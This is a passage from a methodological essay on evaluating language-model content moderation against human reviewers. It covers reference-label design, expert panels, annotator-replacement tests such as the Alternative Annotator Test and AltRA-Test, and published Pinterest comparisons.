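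Longer definitions also made models agree more with one another. On real ChatGPT conversations, two models disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 cases with a one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 with the constitution. This is the paper's headline 57-fold reduction. Part of it may have come from the models flagging fewer conversations. The harassment constitution allows a flag only when every required element is unambiguously present, and two models that flagged nothing would never disagree. A chance-corrected measure would help to separate this effect from a real improvement in agreement.

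There is still a good case for the approach. A model adopts new rulings faster than people do, and it doesn't skip a category because another seems to fit better, as some of the annotators did. The rulings are also in writing, so anyone with access to the document can challenge them.

The main objection is that the method is circular. If a model's reading of the policy defines the correct label, a person who disagrees is wrong by definition, and other models score well by reading the policy as that model does. Agreement among several models reduces this problem only if they don't make the same mistakes, because if they all misread the policy in the same way, there would be no disagreement to investigate.

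Berlin and Swanda's results show why independent human labels are still necessary. The first harassment constitution, applied to HarmBench, missed 26 items that were harassment according to the human labels. All four annotators had labelled 23 of them as harassment. Most of the missed items were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, and the constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. Revisions raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65, but the later version still missed 48% of the harassment that people had identified.

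In this comparison, Berlin and Swanda use the human labels to judge the document, but elsewhere they do the reverse and conclude that annotators often failed to follow it. Either the document or the labels may be wrong for a particular item, and collecting more model labels can't show which. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide, for example, whether inventing a scandal about a politician counts as harassment.

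One annotator can also notice something that a consistent model would miss. Only one of the four annotators flagged a request for an article claiming that the Armenian genocide's death toll was grossly inflated. Berlin and Swanda found that the hate speech constitution did not address genocide denial. If three models had all permitted the request, their agreement would have hidden the gap.

A long written definition is therefore useful for drafting labels and finding missing rules. Before the draft labels can serve as a reference, policy authors should label a random sample without seeing the models' answers, then investigate every difference between their labels and the models'.

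### Seniority and forced agreement

Panels can also agree for bad reasons. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 written cases of suspected brain disease, first alone and then in a meeting. Their average agreement rose from 52% to 94%, but their average confidence, which was 85% before the meeting, did not increase. The pilot study was too small to show whether the experts persuaded one another on cases that remained uncertain or some gave way to reach an agreement.

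A facilitator made sure that every expert could speak and asked for arguments supporting each diagnosis. Such facilitation matters even more if one panellist manages the others or wrote the moderation policy. Panellists should defer to the policy's author about what a clause is meant to prohibit, but not about what a slang word means. It helps if junior members speak first and everyone votes privately after the discussion.

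A platform that keeps the original labels can also check whether the panel defers to its senior expert. Suppose the senior expert is initially outvoted on 50 posts, and the panel eventually adopts that expert's label on 45 of them. The panel may be deferring, or the senior expert may be right more often. To find out, the platform can have the panel settle a random half of such posts through anonymous written arguments. If the panel adopts the senior expert's label much less often in that half, rank probably influenced the other decisions.

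Some studies require panellists to agree. In *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, a diagnosis needed votes from four of the seven panellists. If no diagnosis got four votes, the panellists in the minority had to choose again from a narrower list. Anyone who strongly objected could send the others a written argument, but had to conform if the majority did not change its mind within seven days. This procedure always produces a label, but the "consensus" can include people who still disagree. A platform that uses this procedure should record the dissent.

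Comparing panels also shows how much a label depends on who took part. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, divided six experts into two panels and gave both the same 20 patients to measure how well the panels agreed. A platform with enough experts could do the same with a small part of its golden set.

### Panels that see the model's answer first

The ear study also withheld from its panel the results of most of the tests it was evaluating. If panellists know a test's result, they may use it in their diagnosis, and the test will then appear more accurate than it is. This is called *incorporation bias*. In the review by Bertens and colleagues, 21 of the 53 studies that reported what the panel could see showed it everything.

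A model's label can influence a moderation panel in the same way, especially if it comes with a fluent explanation. The bias may be hard to notice, because panellists will feel they reached the decision themselves.

Reference labels can be biased if the model's answers determine which labels are reviewed, even when a panel first labels everything independently. In *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring’s artificial intelligence*, McCray, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested software for detecting broken braces in patients' photographs. Three orthodontists set the initial reference. When the software's answer differed from theirs, an outside expert saw both answers and made the final decision. The researchers describe this as a way to reduce the effect of fatigue and bias on difficult cases. At least one author is affiliated with DentalMonitoring, which makes the software.

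When an outside expert reviews only the items where the model and the panel disagree, the review can raise the model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model disagrees with a panel on 50 of 1,000 items, so its accuracy is 95%. If the expert sides with the model on 25 of them, its accuracy rises to 97.5%. Some of those corrections may be right. But if the model and the panel agree on the wrong label for another 20 items, the expert never sees them, and they still count as correct.

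*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* has a similar weakness. When the algorithm and a human grader agreed on an image that had not gone to adjudication, the researchers used the agreed grade as the reference, so any mistake the two shared counted as correct for both.

Two studies in the review by Bertens and colleagues used a better procedure, in which the panel made one diagnosis without the test result and another with it. A moderation panel could likewise commit to a label before seeing the model's answer, then reconsider it afterward. The initial label is fairer for scoring the model. Reconsidering it may reveal a human mistake or a gap in the policy, but the panel should also reconsider a random sample of posts on which it and the model agreed.

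### When to keep more than one answer

Sometimes a panel understands the policy and the post and still can't agree. The platform can then record the split in the golden set, such as three votes for "violation" and two for "permitted".

Such a split is only a rough estimate of wider opinion. If 80% of all experts would call a post a violation, a random five of them will still split three to two about a quarter of the time. A platform that wants to know how divided its experts are about a post needs more than five labels for it.

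A split also doesn't show who disagrees. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that a majority vote can hide the views of a minority group, including the people a comment attacks. They used a dataset in which five people rated each of 107,620 comments for toxicity. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", the raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

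Their method, *jury learning*, trains a model to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment. The operator chooses how many jurors come from each gender, racial or political group, such as six women and six men. The software repeatedly draws 12 raters who fit that description, predicts their ratings and averages them. The median of these averages becomes the decision. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

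The researchers asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the responses. On average, the juries included 2.9 times as many non-white people as the original dataset did, and they changed the decision on 14% of comments. This shows that the choice of raters can matter a great deal when they have no detailed policy to follow, though it doesn't mean the original decisions were wrong.

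The jurors' ratings are also only predictions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's estimate of an individual's rating was off by 0.61 on average. Since a rating of 1 was enough to count as toxic, an error of that size could easily reverse one person's vote. The model's estimate of the average rating for a group of ten was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.27.

Jury learning suits questions that a policy leaves to people's reactions, such as whether a community would find a joke demeaning. It can also help policy authors see which groups a proposed rule would satisfy. It is a poor way to decide whether a post breaks a detailed rule, because a majority of any jury can misread the rule. For such decisions, the platform should ask the rule's author for a ruling and use it as the reference label.

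If the author can't yet give one, the platform should keep all five experts' labels and mark the post as contested. It can then report raters' scores on contested posts separately, so that nobody loses marks for choosing an answer that two of the experts chose.

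## Designing a fair test of a model against human raters

A platform with a golden set can score its human reviewers and a model against the same reference labels. The comparison is fair only if both had the same task, and the platform has to make most of the decisions that affect fairness before anyone labels a post.

### The same policy, content and question

The reference labels, the reviewers and the model should all follow the same version of the policy. Suppose a platform bans the sale of pocket knives in March, but its reference labels date from February. A model given the March policy will flag the knives and be marked wrong, while reviewers who still apply the old rule from memory will score well. The platform should also keep the same model version and prompt throughout the test, because changing either means testing a different rater.

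Models and people often receive different versions of a post. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest's model gets the title, the text, either the image or selected video frames, and an expert-reviewed policy description. If a violation appears between those frames, only a person who watches the video can find it. Missing the violation should still count against the model if the platform plans to run the model on frames, but it doesn't show that the model misread the policy.

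Seeing the earlier comment in a conversation can affect how a reply is labeled as much as seeing an image can. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label comments on news articles, had models label replies with and without the comment being answered. A platform can do the same before the main test. If many of the model's labels change when it sees the earlier comment, the human reviewers need to see that comment too.

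The model and the human raters must also answer the same question. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) notes that many public datasets merge several rules into one label, and it separates three: whether offensive language dominates a text, whether its author expresses or encourages harm, and whether it gives usable instructions for causing harm. A message asking how to kill someone and escape punishment breaks the second rule but not the third, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both. A merged label would have hidden this mistake, so a test should include posts that break one rule but not another.

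### Keeping test posts out of prompt tuning

Teams usually try many prompts before they settle on one, and the winning prompt's score is partly luck. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 200 posts, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. If chance affected each prompt independently, the best would score about 94%. On new posts, it would score about 90%.

The platform can prevent this by dividing the golden set before tuning starts. It writes the prompt using one part, then scores the final version once on the other. Near-identical posts, such as copies of one meme, should all go in the same part.

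The cut-off at which a model flags a post needs the same care. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Anthropic's Haiku flagged 22.3% of about 1.25 million comments when it used its own idea of toxicity. It flagged 65.1% of the comments with toxic reference labels and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others. These figures imply that about 8% of the comments were toxic by the reference labels, so Haiku flagged nearly three times as many.

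The study therefore also scored models after adjusting them to flag as many comments as the reference labels did. This helps to distinguish a model that ranks comments poorly from one that ranks them well but flags too many. A platform running its own test should set the cut-off using the tuning posts. Using the test labels would fit the model to the number of violations in the test, which the reviewers don't know.

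Public datasets are also riskier than a platform's unpublished golden set, because a model may have seen the answers in training. The same study marks which of its classifiers were trained partly on the dataset used to test them.

### Hiding who gave each label

Experts who later judge whether the model or the reference label was right about a post shouldn't know which label came from the model. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of labels for distorted patterns of thinking, three experts reviewed 101 texts on which a model's label differed from the existing reference label. They saw both labels in random order, without their sources, and could choose either label, both, neither, or part of one.

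Each of the three experts chose the model's labels about as often as the reference labels. But they agreed poorly with one another, with pairwise kappas of 0.44, 0.16 and 0.11. The study concluded that it could not show which set was better. Blinding removes one source of bias, but it can't correct for differences in how experts interpret the categories.

Experts should see only each decision's label and perhaps the policy clause, because a fluent paragraph of reasoning or a confidence score can reveal which decisions came from the model even when the raters' names are removed.

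### Choosing the human baseline

"As good as people" can mean several things:

| Human baseline | What the comparison can tell a platform |
|---|---|
| One ordinary reviewer | Whether the model matches the single review that most posts get now |
| A majority of three reviewers | Whether it can replace a more careful process, such as the labelling behind a violation-rate estimate |
| An expert who did not help set the reference labels | Whether it matches the people the platform trusts most |

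The result can depend on whether the model is compared with one reviewer or with the majority vote of several. A model that is right on 94% of posts is more accurate than one reviewer who is right on 90%, but less accurate than the majority vote of three such reviewers, which is right on about 97% if their mistakes are independent.

Before Pinterest starts using a violation rate based on model labels, it compares the labels with majority votes of three people. Dobi and colleagues explain that the differences must fall within limits set for each policy. It makes sense to use a stricter baseline than one reviewer here, because a systematic error in the model's labels would distort the rate every day.

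If the platform wants to know whether a model could take over the ordinary queue, it should mix the test posts into that queue so that reviewers label them at their usual pace. The test would overstate how well the platform's reviewers perform if they had unlimited time, and understate it if untrained crowd workers took their place.

### Agreement figures that don't belong side by side

A model can appear better or worse than people simply because of how a study calculates agreement. Suppose five people and a model are each right on 80% of posts and make mistakes independently:

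| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---:|
| One person and another person | 68% |
| The model and one person | 68% |
| The model and the majority of the five people | 77% |
| One person and the majority of the five, including that person's vote | 81% |

Although the model is exactly as good as each person, it looks nine points better if a study compares the model's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two people. It looks about five points worse if the people are also scored against the majority, because each person's own vote helped decide that majority.

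Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score texts on six features, such as how much they resembled instructions, then used fixed formulas to turn those scores into a separate label under each rule. To check these automatic labels, five people with backgrounds in language technology labelled 200 texts without seeing the scores, the automatic labels or any model's predictions.

| Rule | Two people | One person and the automatic label | Majority of people and the automatic label |
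|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offensive language | 70% | 77% | 82% |
| Harmful intent | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Usable instructions | 83% | 92% | 98% |

Comparing only the first and last columns gives the automatic labels a lead of 12 to 15 points, but four to six of those points come from replacing individual raters with their majority vote.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how "uncertain" answers were counted. Annotators could answer "uncertain", but the automatic label was always "safe" or "unsafe". If one annotator was uncertain and another was not, the pair counted as disagreeing, whereas texts that an annotator marked "uncertain" were left out of that annotator's comparison with the automatic label. Suppose each annotator independently chose "uncertain" for 5% of texts, and two annotators who both gave a definite answer agreed 80% of the time. Measured human agreement would be about 72%,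 while an equally good rater that was never uncertain would get 80%. This difference is close to the published gap for harmful intent.

Zhang and colleagues used the figures to check their automatic labels, and the figures are encouraging for that purpose. They did not claim that the labels were better than people's. A fair comparison of a model with a person would score both against the same other raters and treat uncertain answers in the same way.

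### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this kind of *leave-one-out comparison* into a statistical test. It asks whether a model could replace a member of a group of human raters:

1. **Collect the labels.** At least three people and the model independently label the same posts. The t-test in step 4 needs at least 30 posts, and 50 to 100 are often enough.
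2. **Hold out one person.** For each post, calculate what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the held-out person, and what share gave the same label as the model.
3. **Compare the two shares.** Whichever is higher earns a point for that post, and if they are equal, both the person and the model earn one. The share of posts on which each earns a point is its *advantage rate*.
4. **Apply the cost allowance.** Human labels cost more, so the test lets the model fall slightly short. The allowance, ε, is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus ε.
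5. **Repeat for every person and correct for multiple tests**, since several tests give the model several chances to win by luck.
6. **Calculate the winning rate**, the share of people against whom the model wins. The model passes if it wins against at least half.

For held-out person j, the test statistic is:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the person's advantage rate minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of the difference across posts, and n is the number of posts. A strongly negative t favours the model.

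The correction in step 5 is the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which works even though each person's result depends on the others' labels. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m people, the limit for the i-th smallest is:

(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three people, the limits are 0.0091, 0.0182 and 0.0273. The largest p-value within its limit counts as a win, and so do all smaller ones.

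### A worked example

Suppose three reviewers and a model label 100 posts (the figures are invented):

| Posts | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Model | Who gains |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | violation | violation | violation | violation | Nobody |
| 48 | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted | Nobody |
| 7 | permitted | permitted | permitted | violation | Every reviewer, over the model |
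| 12 | permitted | violation | violation | violation | The model, over A |
| 8 | permitted | violation | permitted | permitted | The model, over B |
| 3 | permitted | permitted | violation | permitted | The model, over C |
| 4 | permitted | permitted | violation | violation | Nobody |

Only A permitted 12 of the posts. When A is held out, the model agrees with both remaining reviewers on these posts and A agrees with neither, so only the model earns a point for each. When B is held out, B and the model both earn a point because they gave the same label.

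On the last four posts, the model matches C but not A or B. When A is held out, A matches B and the model matches C, so each matches one of the two remaining reviewers. With only three reviewers, the model is therefore not penalized for matching a lone dissenter.

With an allowance of 0.1, the results are:

| Held-out reviewer | Reviewer's advantage rate | Model's advantage rate | t | p-value | Limit | Does the model win? |
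|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 88% | 93% | −3.45 | 0.0004 | 0.0091 | Yes |
| B | 92% | 93% | −2.83 | 0.003 | 0.0182 | Yes |
| C | 97% | 93% | −1.90 | 0.030 | 0.0273 | No |

For A, the difference d̄ is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.435, so t is (−0.05 − 0.10) / (0.435 / 10), or −3.45. The model beats two of the three reviewers, a winning rate of 0.67, so it passes. Without the correction, it would also have beaten C, even though C did better than the model, because the p-value for C is below the usual 0.05.

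The allowance decides this result. At 0.05 the model would beat nobody and fail, and at 0.15 it would beat all three.

### What a pass means

This test can count a win for the model even when the model ties with a human rater or does slightly worse. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students and a model graded answers to 74 questions. The model and the third student had the same advantage rate, 0.892, and the test still counted a win for the model.

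Calderon and colleagues tried different allowances on ten datasets. Above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset, and below 0.05 almost none did. A platform should therefore choose the allowance before it sees any results. It should also be careful with the recommended values, which are most lenient towards the model when the human raters are experts, because expert labels cost the most. In moderation, the platform keeps the savings, but the extra mistakes harm users. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance to zero to test whether a model is better than people.

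When violations are rare, a model that permits every post could pass a moderation test. In one study, annotators gave the top score 89% of the time in one dataset, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. The study's solution is to give each post a weight of one divided by the share of posts with the same majority label. If 5 of 100 posts are violations, each violation has a weight of 20 and each permitted post about 1.05, so the two groups have equal influence.

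A model can also pass because the annotators it is compared with are careless. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish how well the annotators agreed and, when agreement is low, to use a small allowance and more items.

The study covered six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results varied between questions about the same material. For photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape. A platform should likewise test each policy separately, because a model that passes on spam may fail on harassment.

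A model that passes the test can still produce misleading statistics. In the worked example, the model flagged 41 posts, while the majority flagged 30 and the three reviewers averaged 31. A violation rate based on the model's labels would be more than a third higher than one based on the majority's. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of how model labels can lead researchers to false conclusions, compared this risk with the test's results on five labelling tasks. Models with higher advantage rates usually carried less risk, but passing did not guarantee reliable conclusions.

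When a platform has a golden set, a variant of the test is often more suitable. Calderon and colleagues designed it for cases with only one trusted expert. It scores the model and each ordinary reviewer against the expert's labels, without holding out any reviewer. A platform can use the labels in its golden set in place of the expert's. The model is then marked right when it applies the policy correctly, even where most reviewers misread the policy in the same way.

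### AltRA-Test: when reviewers label different posts

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label many of the same posts, which rarely happens in review queues. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each rated only 10 pairs of texts. The test for each annotator had too little data for the winning rate to be informative, so the study reported only how often the model did at least as well as the held-out person.

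In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, proposed a method that never needs to know who gave which label. Several of them had also worked on the earlier test. The new one asks what happens to agreement when the model's label replaces one human label on every post:

1. Draw a random sample of posts from the test set, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original set.
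2. For each post, draw k human labels at random. The usual choice is three.
3. Make a copy of these labels in which the model's label replaces one of the human labels, chosen at random.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels (R_h) and for the mixed labels (R_m).
5. Repeat several hundred times to see how much the results vary by chance.

The change in agreement and the permitted loss are:

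Δ = R_m − R_h

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

The model passes if the 5th percentile of Δ + ε across the repeated samples is above zero. The constant c is normally 0.1, which lets disagreement rise by at most a tenth. The fraction k_c / k adjusts for the number of labels per post, since replacing one label in ten matters less than replacing one in three. The fraction equals 1 when each post has three labels.

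If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the permitted loss is 0.04. If alpha is 0.90, the permitted loss is 0.01. The permitted loss therefore shrinks as the human raters agree more, whereas the earlier test's allowance depends on what kind of raters they are.

In the worked example, the reviewers' alpha is 0.58. Replacing a random reviewer's label on each post with the model's raises it to about 0.61, so Δ + ε is about 0.07. With only 100 posts, the 5th percentile of Δ + ε would be about −0.02 and the model would fail, but with 300 posts in the same proportions, it would be about +0.02 and the model would pass.

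Alpha rises mostly because the model's extra flags make violations more common, which increases the disagreement expected by chance. The share of label pairs that disagree falls only from 18.0% to 17.6%, so the rise doesn't show that the model's labels are much closer to the reviewers' than theirs are to each other. A model can therefore score better on this test by flagging too much, so a platform should always compare flagging rates as well.

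### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98% of the better models passed, as did about 1% of the worse ones. With only two labels, 82% of the better models passed. Most moderation tests have two labels, so a platform may need more than the 100 items that are often enough for other tasks.

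They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of data, which left 201 pairs of a model and a dataset:

| Prompt | Pairs that passed |
|---|---:|
| Step-by-step reasoning (the standard prompt) | 71 (35.3%) |
| Five worked examples | 71 (35.3%) |
| Instructions only | 75 (37.3%) |
| Majority vote of these three | 83 (41.3%) |
| The best prompt for each model | 95 (47.3%) |

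The last figure is probably too high. The proof that the test rarely accepts a bad model assumes that researchers choose the model and prompt without looking at the test items. Here, each model had up to five attempts on the same items. If a bad model had a 5% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, it would have a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Different prompts for one model tend to produce similar labels, so the actual chance is lower.

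The overall rate also averages over large differences between models. Eleven of the 18 were fairly small open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets.

The task mattered even more. Every model passed at guessing the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset of hate speech. The human labellers of the hate speech had an alpha of 0.53, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's best result was a mixed alpha of 0.51. That drop of 0.02 was within the margin, but the estimate was too uncertain for a pass. A fail therefore means only that the data didn't show the model to be good enough, not that the model is worse than people.

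One dataset of photographs had independent correct answers, so the researchers could check the test's decisions. People were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when each item has a clear answer, such as whether a picture shows a cat, but weaker evidence that it works for disputed policy decisions.

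The two tests can give different results. Omar and colleagues compared them in 94 cases, with an allowance of 0.1 for the older test, and the results matched in 68. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. A platform that runs both tests and reports the more favorable result is making the same mistake as one that uses the test posts to choose its best prompt.

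### When people barely agree, or agree for the wrong reasons

AltRA-Test works only when the human raters agree reasonably well. In the simulations, when alpha among the human raters was below 0.05, a model that assigned labels at random passed 62% to 92% of the time, because the people's labels were almost random too. The random model never passed when alpha was above 0.1. To be safe, Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

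Agreement on ordinary moderation traffic can fall below that level even when the reviewers are competent. The two equally skilled raters in the earlier table had a kappa of 0.06 when violations made up 0.2% of posts, and their alpha would be about as low. The platform would need to add likely violations to the test set, and the result would then apply to that mix of posts.

A model can also pass the test while matching a smaller group of raters poorly. In simulations with two groups of raters who held different views, a model that matched the views of the larger group usually passed, but one that matched the views of a much smaller group rarely did, even when it made fewer random errors than the human raters.

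The researchers found signs of this in real data, using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. Four models, each using its best prompt, passed the test against the whole pool. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one also failed in two other groups. The failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model some could be due to chance, so they justify collecting more labels from those raters but don't prove that the models treat them unfairly.

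On a platform, the small group might be the policy experts. If five experts and 50 frontline reviewers label the same posts, and the reviewers misread a policy clause in the same way, a model that repeats their mistake will pass the test. A model that applies the clause correctly may fail because it lowers the pool's agreement. The platform can avoid this by running the test with only the experts, if enough of them have labelled each post, or by scoring both the model and the reviewers against the golden set.

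## What published comparisons have found

Pinterest's two 2026 papers come closest to a fair test of models against working moderators. Ordinary reviewers and models labelled the same golden sets, and the company scored both against labels its experts had settled on. Each of the other comparisons below lacks professional reviewers, independent reference labels or both.

### What F1 measures

Most of these studies summarise a rater's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

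F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and one point means 0.01. The rater in the first worked example, with a precision of 45% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 0.58.

Precision depends on how common violations are, so F1 does too. With the same skill, that rater would have an F1 of 0.88 if 50% of the posts were violations instead of 2%, and 0.14 if 0.2% were. F1 is useful for comparing raters on the same set of posts, but a model with an F1 of 0.9 on one dataset may be no better than a model with an F1 of 0.6 on another.

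### Pinterest's test of early-2026 models

Dobi and colleagues tested raters in two unnamed policy areas, A and B. Their baseline is one review by a trained professional who is not a policy expert. The table shows how other raters' recall and false positive rates differed from that baseline, in percentage points. Higher recall and lower false positive rates are better.

| Rater | A: F1 | A: recall | A: false positive rate | B: F1 | B: recall | B: false positive rate |
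|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.7 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three models | −1.8 | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +4.0 | +3.3 | +2.4 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −3.8 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −4.5 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4, complete policy document | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.3 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
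| GPT-5, baseline prompt | −8.5 | −8.4 | +4.5 | – | – | – |

GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the other models from early 2026. Newer models had replaced all of them by December 2026.

The majority vote of three models scored close to a single reviewer, but its F1 was lower than that of a three-reviewer majority vote, by 5.2 points in area A and 3.3 points in area B. Dobi and colleagues conclude that their automated pipeline performs on par with human review. That is a reasonable description of how it compares with one ordinary reviewer, but it overstates how the pipeline compares with the three-person vote that Pinterest used before it switched to models.

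The paper also says that the best individual models were modestly behind one reviewer and that voting closed most of the gap. Its table doesn't quite support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of the reviewer in area A and 2.4 points ahead in area B, so the vote had a lower F1 than Gemini in both areas. Voting did reduce false positives. In area A, the three-model majority flagged fewer permitted posts than the reviewer, while Gemini flagged more.

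The smallest differences may be due to chance. The table of results gives neither the number of posts nor margins of error. If a golden set contained 500 violations and a reviewer found 80% of them, the margin of error on that recall would be about 3.5 points either way. Scoring everyone on the same posts makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of 0.2 points is still very weak evidence of a real difference. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a 14-point drop in recall.

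Two features of area A could have raised the models' scores there. Pinterest had tuned its prompts for that area to produce few false positives, and Tian and colleagues describe its engineers repeatedly revising prompts and testing them on a golden set. If the final scores came from the posts used in this testing, they are probably somewhat too high. Experts had also reconsidered labels in area A's golden set. If they looked mainly at posts where a model's label differed from theirs, their changes could have raised the model's score but not lowered it. In area B, experts had not yet reviewed the prompt.

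### Similar F1, different mistakes

In area A, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same F1, 8.5 and 8.8 points below the reviewer's. Out of 1,000 violations, GPT-5 would miss 84 more than the reviewer and Opus would miss 140 more. Out of 1,000 permitted posts, GPT-5 would wrongly flag 45 more than the reviewer and Opus 27 fewer.

The difference becomes much larger when violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 broke the rule and the error rates stayed the same on live traffic, then in a million posts GPT-5 would wrongly flag about 45,000 more posts than the reviewer, and Opus about 27,000 fewer. Choosing Opus would mean 56 more missed violations. The real numbers of false positives would be smaller, because a golden set contains more borderline posts than live traffic does, but a platform that looked only at F1 would consider the two models interchangeable.

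For this reason, Dobi and colleagues explain, Pinterest tunes its prompts to avoid false positives, even if the model then misses more violations.

A model's strictness also varied with its instructions. GPT-5.4's recall was ten points higher and its false positive rate five points higher when it received the complete policy document than in its high-reasoning configuration. Opus was more cautious about flagging than the reviewer in area A but flagged more permitted posts in area B, where both the policy and the prompt were different. A platform therefore can't assume that a model lenient under one policy will be lenient under another.

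The figures for area A are also slightly inconsistent. Opus and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning have the same false positive rate and the same reported precision, 1.7 points above the reviewer's, but their recall differs by six points. If both models had labelled the same posts, matching on the first two measures would mean their recall matched too. Either one of the figures is wrong or the models labelled slightly different posts. The broad pattern still holds, but the exact numbers are somewhat less reliable.

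### Older models and adult content

Tian and colleagues ran a similar test on Pinterest's adult-content golden set, with models from 2024 and 2025. Some models received two prompts, one written to minimise false positives and one to balance the two kinds of mistake. The differences are again in percentage points from one reviewer:

| Rater | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
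| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced | +3.1 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5, few false positives | −6.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | −0.5 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| GPT-4o, balanced | −1.5 | +6.6 | +18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | −0.5 | +22.5 | +47.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few false positives | −1.0 | +19.5 | +43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, balanced | −2.7 | +22.6 | +57.2 |
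| Gemini 2.5 Flash, few false positives | −1.2 | +17.3 | +39.9 |

With the balanced prompt, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had an F1 score half a point below the reviewer's, but Gemini's false positive rate was more than 27 points higher than GPT-4.1's.

Pinterest doesn't publish the reviewer's own scores, but these differences are large enough to allow an estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall (the share of violations it found) was 22.6 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, so the reviewer found at most 77.4% of violations. The published differences in precision, recall and false positives are consistent with a reviewer who found about 75% of violations and wrongly flagged about 12% of permitted posts, on a set in which nearly 60% of posts were violations. That would give the reviewer an F1 of about 0.82.

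By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about a third of the permitted posts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 60%. Their F1 scores stayed close to the reviewer's because most posts in the set were violations, which kept precision fairly high. If only 2% of posts were violations and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would be about 0.20 for the reviewer, 0.10 for GPT-4.1 and 0.06 for Gemini.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest cite the adult-content test to support model labelling, reporting accuracy within about 3.2% of a human reviewer's and F1 within about 0.5%. Those figures match GPT-4.1's results but don't include its 20-point increase in false positives.

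The estimates also show how much reviewers' mistakes overlap. If three reviewers each found 75% of violations and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would find about 84%, a gain of nine points. The actual gain was four points. With independent mistakes, the vote should also have cut the false positive rate by about eight points, but it fell by less than three. Reviewers must therefore share many of their errors, perhaps because the policy is unclear to all of them or because a post is hard to read. More votes would do little to correct shared errors.

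Prompts affected the models to very different degrees. With the prompt written to reduce false positives, GPT-5's false positive rate was 17 points lower and its recall was almost 24 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results hardly changed, and its false positive rate was still 43.5 points above the reviewer's.

In the later test, no model's false positive rate was more than 4.5 points above the reviewer's. Better models probably account for part of this improvement, but the policies, prompts and golden sets also differed.

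### Reviewers scored against their own labels

People did much better than models in a study of brand safety, the work of keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers dislike. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers at the company Zefr, using 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos were divided equally between three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Reviewers checked each video for one category, and about 55% of the videos fell into the category they were checked for.

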